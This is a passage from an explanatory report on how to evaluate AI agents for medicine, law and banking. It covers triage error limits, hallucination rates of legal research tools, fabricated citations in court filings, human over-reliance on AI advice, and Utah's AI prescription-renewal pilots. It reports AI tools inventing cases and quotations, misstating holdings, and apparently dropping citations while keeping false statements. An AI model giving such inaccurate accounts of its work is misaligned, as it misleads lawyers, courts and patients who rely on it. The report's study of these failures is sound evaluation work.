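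Each urgency class then needs its own limit, such as 1% for emergencies, 3% for patients who should see a doctor within two days and 10% for those who can wait weeks. These numbers are invented, and a clinic would have to set its own. With a single limit for all patients, a system could pass by doing well on common, mild cases while failing many of the dangerous ones. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 9.0% of all the cases with one correct level, but 51.6% of emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, shows the same problem in newer models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all scenarios but 8% of the high-risk ones, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

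The criterion also needs a limit on over-triage, because an agent that sends everybody to the emergency department will never miss an emergency. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) found that language models asked directly for a triage decision over-triaged up to half of the cases in one set. Their system, which makes a model work through telephone nurses' written guidelines, over-triaged at most 2% while keeping under-triage low.

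For relevant changes, the clinic would set a minimum share of cases in which the advice changes as the doctors say it should. An agent whose advice became less urgent after blood tests confirmed ketoacidosis would score lower on this measure, even if it never reacted to irrelevant details.

Finally, the clinic needs enough different cases. By the same calculation that gave the law firm 2,995 test memos, it would need 299 independent emergencies without a single flip to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% produce one. Variants of one case are not independent. If n answers come from cases with m variants each, and answers to the same case have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

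n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the 64 emergency answers in the ChatGPT Health test would be worth about five. A clinic with limited time should therefore write more emergencies before it writes more variants of each.

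## Legal research tools: unstable answers and invented citations

A lawyer can check an AI tool's work more easily than a patient can, because a citation leads to a document that the lawyer can open. It takes a minute to discover that a case doesn't exist, but a lawyer may have to read a whole judgment to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument. A legal agent's profile should therefore split source integrity into separate error rates for invented cases and for real cases that don't support the argument. It should also record whether the agent gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

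The table gives an example of each failure, taken from *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) and *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025).

| Failure | Example | Check that finds it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Look up the citation | Liu and colleagues |
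| Real case that does not support the claim | Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court decided | Read the case | Magesh and colleagues |
| Lost limiting clause | A tool suggested that a dying person's statement could be evidence in any case, but the rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases | Read the full rule | Magesh and colleagues |
| Changed answer | Asked the same free-speech question repeatedly, GPT-4o sometimes upheld a restriction and sometimes rejected it | Ask again | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme |

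### The Stanford study of commercial tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In 2023 and early 2024, both launched AI tools that use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a legal database, and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

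Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested such claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because a higher court had overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong.

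They graded each answer by hand for correctness and for whether its cited sources supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

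| Product (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have the same headline hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers. A profile that included hallucinations but not refusals would make the two tools look equally safe.

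Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more room for error. If the risk grew in proportion to length, Lexis+ AI would hallucinate in about 26% of answers as long as Westlaw's, so length could explain roughly half of the gap in hallucination rates. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often after the search had found useful documents, so better searching alone would not have prevented those errors.

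Some errors were also hard to check. Westlaw's answers sometimes included a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then removed citations to bad law. That would leave the false statement in place without the citation, which was the reader's best means of catching the error.

The grading was fairly repeatable. A fourth person, grading only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers. With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, so the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI is unlikely to be due to chance.

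Thomson Reuters objected to the study twice. The first version had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides instead of case law. The company replied that AI-Assisted Research was the right product for such questions, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The objection was fair, although the company had refused the researchers access to that product three times. When the company granted access, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

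The second objection, made by Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters on the company's blog, was that the study included types of question that customers rarely ask. He wrote that internal tests on customers' real questions showed about 90% accuracy. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. But hallucinations were only slightly less common on general research questions than on those that depended on place or date, so an unusual mix of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the study's results and the company's. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the company's test questions.

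After the tests, LexisNexis released a new version and narrowed its promise of no hallucinations to linked citations. In one of the study's examples, Lexis+ AI was asked about the opinions of a judge who never existed, and it linked to a real case decided by a different judge. Under the narrower promise, that answer contains no hallucination because the linked case exists.

### Later measurements

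These results describe products from spring 2024. The best later test of the same two vendors, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), also comes from Stanford but covers a narrower task. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states and compared the answers with a survey by government lawyers. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

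Half of the provisions that Westlaw's tool reported were not in the government survey, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions in the survey. A law firm could catch most of Westlaw's errors by reading the statutes the tool cited, but it would have no citations to check for a state that Lexis+ AI had left out.

The true scores may be somewhat higher, because the government lawyers had missed some provisions themselves. When Afane and colleagues corrected for this, the accuracy of a research tool that some of them had helped to build rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit.

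Results on ordinary research questions look better. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI collected 200 questions from law firms and had lawyers and librarians grade the answers without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products and ChatGPT were 78% to 81% accurate, and all four scored higher overall than lawyers working without AI. The specialist products beat ChatGPT mainly in citing valid sources. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the study leaves out the market leaders. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which tends to make the field look better than it is.

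None of these studies covers CoCounsel Legal, which Thomson Reuters launched in August 2025.

Many people draft with a general chatbot instead. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive default ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had a different name. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early models to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. In a brief with 20 independent citations, the chance of at least one false citation is 22% at the 1.2% rate and 74% at the 6.6% rate.

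The newest evidence is more encouraging, but it concerns statutes rather than cases. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on citing Thai statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited, while some small open models invented around a fifth. Because a statute book is much smaller than the body of American case law, this doesn't establish that the same models have stopped inventing cases.

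### The same question, asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They took 500 cases that judges in US federal appeals courts had decided two to one. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make it less likely that models would recognise the case. The researchers then asked each model 20 times which party should win, with the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of the output, set to zero. A model was unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

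| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The model o1, whose temperature is fixed at a higher value, gave unstable answers to 14 of the 50 questions it received. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more stable.

These are close cases on which judges disagreed, so it may be reasonable for a model's answers to vary. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only a different weighing of the arguments. But a lawyer who reads only one of those answers sees a competent case for one side and no sign that the next run might favour the other. More stable answers aren't necessarily more accurate, either. Claude was far more stable than GPT-4o but agreed with the courts about equally often.

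Suppose a model favours the landlord in 70% of runs and the tenant in 30%. Asking once cannot reveal this. Asking twice produces conflicting answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and asking five times does so 83% of the time. If the model favours the landlord in 95% of runs, 20 runs will all agree 36% of the time. Repeated runs can therefore miss instability, so the instability figures in the table are minimums.

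A benchmark that asks each question once also hides the problem, because GPT-4o's average can stay near 54% while many individual answers change. The Stanford hallucination rates have the same limitation, because the researchers graded one answer per question. A law firm should ask each question more than once when it tests an agent. In real work, it should repeat the important questions and have a lawyer decide whenever the answers conflict.

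### Court cases and the missing denominator

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It had 206 entries on 10 July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The legal AI vendor Vaquill reports 2,184 entries for 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The database therefore grew by about four cases a day between the first two dates and five a day between the last two.

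The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that such a case can arise even with a specialist tool. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking charges and was appealing against a sentence increase for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

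Every authority in question was real, but three quotations were invented. The brief also cited one case as reversing a sentence increase that the court had upheld. In another case, the court had removed the increase for a reason irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant had conceded the leadership role that the brief described as unproved. Checking only that each cited authority existed would not have caught any of these errors.

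The lawyer, who had not been disciplined in 40 years, admitted that he had not checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Cases like this prove that a failure happens, but counting them doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. If 2,000 of them contained invented material, the rate would be 1% out of 200,000 filings but 0.01% out of 20 million. The trend is just as hard to interpret. If lawyers used AI in ten times as many filings and the share containing invented cases halved, the count would still rise fivefold, even though the tools had improved. Judges may also have become better at spotting fakes, and the database can't include the ones they miss.

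The 6.6% figure for GPT-5.1 has a denominator, but it applies to drafts that no lawyer has checked. A law firm can get the figure it needs by logging how many citations its agent produces and how many its lawyers have to correct.

### The duty to verify

US law makes lawyers responsible for what their legal research tools produce and does not license the tools themselves. Most states have adopted versions of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the work of non-lawyers. Under the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI, and the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

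Some courts have since been more specific. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, a change to one state's court rules requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should also vouch for its quotations and its account of what courts held, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The Texas proposal would cover all the errors in the Farris brief.

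There is a good case that lawyers' duty to verify citations is enough. It applies to every tool and doesn't need revising after each release. It falls on people who can lose their licences, and most errors can be discovered before they do harm. The Sixth Circuit took this position in *Farris*, holding that lawyers must verify citations whatever tools they use. Thomson Reuters likewise tells customers not to treat its tool as a substitute for thorough research.

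Lawyers don't always check the citations. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent firms were still submitting them in April 2026. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warned that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. People who represent themselves have no legal training to help them check citations, and often no access to a commercial database.

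This evidence shows that lawyers neglect the duty often enough to burden the courts, and that penalties after the event have not stopped the cases from multiplying. It can't show what share of lawyers neglect the duty, because it has no denominator. A lawyer who checks every statement loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A good profile would help lawyers decide what to check most closely. If a firm knew that its agent rarely invents a case but often misstates what courts held, its lawyers could concentrate on reading the relevant passages instead of just confirming that each link opens.

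So far, software can do only part of the checking. Liu and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent access to legal databases and 1,300 excerpts to check, many with planted errors. It caught 84% of the errors but only 53% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for completeness and precision implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would probably be higher in real briefs, where fewer citations are wrong.

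### Proposed Rule 707

Lawyers have the duty to verify, but proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have judges examine the AI system. The rule would apply when a party presents AI output at trial without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The rule would not cover legal research.

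Under the May 2026 draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the party would have to show that the output is helpful, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would normally need an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate.

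The committee's note tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its output is reproducible, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. A hospital or bank should ask similar questions about the validity and repeatability of a behavioural profile. A model that changes its answer on half of all hard questions would have trouble meeting the reproducibility criterion. However, the draft sets no maximum error rate, and a judge's decision to admit a system's output in one trial would not approve the system for use in later trials.

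Public comments on an earlier draft were mixed. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony cover such analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

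In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not advance it, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. The revised text would need another round of public comment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect until more than three years later. In late 2026 the rule is still a draft. Judges can apply the existing reliability test when an expert witness relies on AI, but it is unclear whether that test applies when no expert testifies.

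## Whether people and other agents rely on AI as far as it deserves

Courts expect lawyers to check what an AI tool gives them, and hospitals usually have a doctor sign what an agent drafts. Both safeguards depend on people noticing when the AI is wrong. A sound behavioural profile won't protect a patient whose doctor approves everything the agent drafts. Researchers can test whether people notice these errors by giving them advice of known quality and recording what they do with it.

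*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) divides appropriate reliance into two parts, following good advice and rejecting bad advice. A test has to measure both, because someone who accepts everything will follow all the good advice without rejecting any of the bad. However, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 30% of evaluations of AI agents assessed human-centred factors.

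### Doctors who receive partly wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

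Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Correct first-choice diagnoses were 18 percentage points less common with flawed advice. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were faulty, so if the sound ones worked equally well in both groups, the loss in reasoning score on the faulty cases was probably nearer 28 points.

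All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course did not make them immune to over-reliance. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped at all.

Telling doctors to distrust the model would not be a good remedy. In a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than equally trained doctors without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it, so those doctors would have done better on average by relying on it more.

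Experience offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

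| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a hospital can't assume that a senior reviewer will catch most of an agent's errors.

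Both experiments used error rates far above what a hospital would accept, and neither took place in a working clinic. One trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

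### When members of the public consult a chatbot

Unlike doctors, members of the public may not know which symptoms matter. In an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing their GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The results come from the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

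| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choose a correct course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons. Users often didn't know what to tell the model, small differences in their questions produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart.

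A behavioural profile made without users would miss most of the errors that arise between patient and model. When evaluators test a model alone, they give it the whole scenario and read the answer themselves. In real use, the patient has to supply the right facts, the model has to interpret them, and the patient has to pick the right advice out of the reply. Suppose patients supply enough facts 60% of the time, the model then names the condition 95% of the time, and patients pick out the right answer 60% of the time. The success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6, or 34%. The two figures for patients are invented, but with figures like these, even a perfect model would raise the success rate only to 36%, and a clinic would gain far more from an agent that asks better questions and gives clearer answers.

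Bean and colleagues also concluded that simulated conversations fail to predict the difficulties that arise with real users. This is a concern for tests such as τ-bench, where a program plays the customer. The three models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the facts from users. A clinic would have to include patients in the test to find out.

### What readers infer from the wording

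A patient who has given an AI the right facts still has to decide how much to believe its answer, usually from the wording alone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to that answer. The 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini.

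The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Readers who saw only the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should have been. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them spot wrong answers. Readers may therefore trust an agent more than they should if it writes long explanations.

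Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result is simulated from existing data, so a new trial with matched wording would be stronger evidence. The method also depends on the model's internal confidence being accurate, and the Princeton researchers found that the confidence some agents state is barely better than guessing.

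Matched wording helped people know when to doubt the model, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They knew too little to improve on the answers they doubted. A pharmacist who doubts a dose can look it up or call the doctor, so an accurate "I am not sure" is more useful in a pharmacy than it was in this experiment.

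People might also learn from experience how far to trust a system, but only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In every earlier conversation, the chatbot had argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the study found no reliable benefit from a good record.

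Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The questions were hard (the average score in a preliminary test was 47%, with two options per question), so participants had little knowledge of their own to use. A doctor knows more but often gets no feedback either. If a wrong renewal causes harm months later in another hospital, the doctor who signed it may never find out.

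### Showing users how reliable the system is

No experiment appears to have measured how seeing a full behavioural profile changes people's reliance on AI. Several have tested simpler labels, with mixed results.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

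The physicians saw both labels together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Only the benchmark figure resembles a behavioural profile. The traffic light is closer to the output checks in the Machine Mindprint proposal, because it averaged ratings from three models of different families. Those models may be better at spotting errors that researchers planted than mistakes they would make themselves.

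*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested statements of how accurate an AI is on a particular kind of case, which are closer to single entries in a profile. The 225 participants sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw suggestions from a mock AI, and some also saw a warning on the kinds of case where the AI did badly.

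On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, but this was not true on the satellite images. They did not clearly beat people who saw the suggestions without warnings on any of the three tasks. The warning that the AI often confused two similar woodpeckers did help people tell the two apart.

In the fake-review task, warning people that the mock AI was often wrong on reviews with more than three exclamation marks did not improve their accuracy on those reviews. The AI was right on only 20% of them, and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who always chose the opposite would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A profile for a pharmacy should therefore include instructions as well as an error rate.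 One instruction might be "look up the kidney results yourself for patients over 75".

General warnings can also reduce reliance on good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people saw a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

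Explanations have a similar weakness. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw a written explanation and from 37.5% when they saw a predicted probability. The differences between the types of support narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that a number may be a better label than a written explanation.

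### Agents that check other agents

Organisations increasingly have one agent check another's work, so the same problem arises even when no human reads the output. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures reliance by how often an agent spends a coin to check a teammate. Four agents play a game in which each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits all four answers correctly. Each agent has four coins and can spend one to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it. If nobody submits in a round, the game removes one agent at random.

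Three of the agents run the model under test. The fourth follows a script, so Chen controls when it is wrong. Chen also compares each model with a version without memory of earlier games, to separate reliance from the model's ordinary caution. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
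|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut it at all. If the partner made an early mistake, the models usually kept checking more than they did when its record was clean, though Sonnet checked the same amount in both cases.

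Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game with a partner that was right for three games and then wrong twice, nearly double its rate with a partner that was always right. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory, while the two Claude models checked the whole team. Sonnet focused on the partner much more after two mistakes in a row than after two mistakes four games apart. A brief outage in one of a bank's agents could therefore change how the others work for some time afterwards.

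Chen uses these results to argue against requiring agents to check each other as much as possible. Flash checked the most, and its agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of Flash's deaths (99%) came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. Chen concludes that requiring suspicion does harm when delays are damaging, and that agents should match their checking to their partner's reliability.

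The conclusion is sensible, but the game supports it less strongly than it seems to. Delay leads to death in the game, whereas a pharmacy can often hold a renewal for an hour with little harm. Flash may also be a weaker player. The puzzles are easy arithmetic, and each model had only five runs with the reliable partner. Checking too little also causes problems. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when working in a chain, because later agents built on earlier errors.

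How much checking is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how well it works. If an agent is wrong with probability e, a reviewer catches a share d of its errors, an uncaught error costs C_w and a review costs C_r, reviewing pays when

e × d × C_w > C_r

Suppose a wrong dose costs 50 times as much as a review and the agent gets 5% of doses wrong. Reviewing every dose is then worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of the errors. Most organisations could estimate the costs and the error rate, but few will know what share of errors their reviewers catch.

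### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Approval records don't show how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 prescription renewals a day and 20 have the wrong dose. A pharmacist who catches 16 of the errors and rejects nothing else approves 98.4% of the drafts. One who catches only four approves 99.6%, a nearly identical rate, but lets through four times as many wrong doses.

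A hospital can measure the difference by planting known errors in the queue, much as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial. If a reviewer approves a planted error, software must stop it before it reaches a patient. If a pharmacist catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. By the same calculation as for the law firm's test memos, a pharmacist would need to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors for the hospital to be 95% confident that the pharmacist catches at least 90%.

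The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, with types and frequencies taken from its behavioural profile. They should include omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that missing information may be particularly hard to notice. A planted error might be an altered quotation or a missing limiting clause for a law firm, or an undeclared debt omitted from a loan summary for a bank.

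The hospital should keep planted errors rare, because reviewers who expect one in every second draft will read more carefully than they normally would. It should also include correct drafts that look unusual and count how many the reviewers reject. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed would give them the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed to adjust their reliance.

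Planted errors can also show which review screen works best. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers that contained known errors. Those who saw relevant passages from the source were faster than those who saw the full document, and about as accurate. Those who saw a language model's explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Someone reviewing prescriptions would probably do better with the patient's kidney results than with the agent's explanation of why the dose is safe.

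A detection rate can then serve as a deployment criterion. Any programme that relies on physicians to review an agent's prescriptions, as Utah's pilots have done, could set a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. If they fall below it, the programme should give them fewer cases or a better screen, or restrict the agent to drugs for which a missed error does little harm.

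## Utah's prescription pilots: autonomy granted in stages

In January 2026 Utah launched the first known US programme meant to let an AI agent renew prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors check every renewal at first, then a shrinking share as the agent's reliability is established, mainly by how often they agree with its decisions.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the programme. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the agency that regulates an industry can together waive a rule for a single company for up to 12 months at a time, but the office can't rewrite the rule. The office and the company Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, although it is published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting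 software do a prescriber's work, but patients kept their right to sue.

### From request to renewal

A patient opens an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose. It then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

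Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about other medicines and any laboratory tests that are due. Then it applies clinical guidelines and either escalates or renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days.

The agent must escalate a case if it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

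The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it includes metformin and several statins, and the same memorandum describes kidney results as relevant to metformin and liver results as relevant to statins.

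### Three pilots and their thresholds

Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they still review every decision, but afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on Politico, reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement specified 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

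The change matters because only five of the 192 drugs are in the class for blood thinners and other anti-clotting drugs. If requests had been spread evenly over the list, 250 of them would have included six or seven from that class, and the agent could have moved to the next stage with almost no evidence about the drugs most likely to cause dangerous bleeding. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement, doctors will check 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

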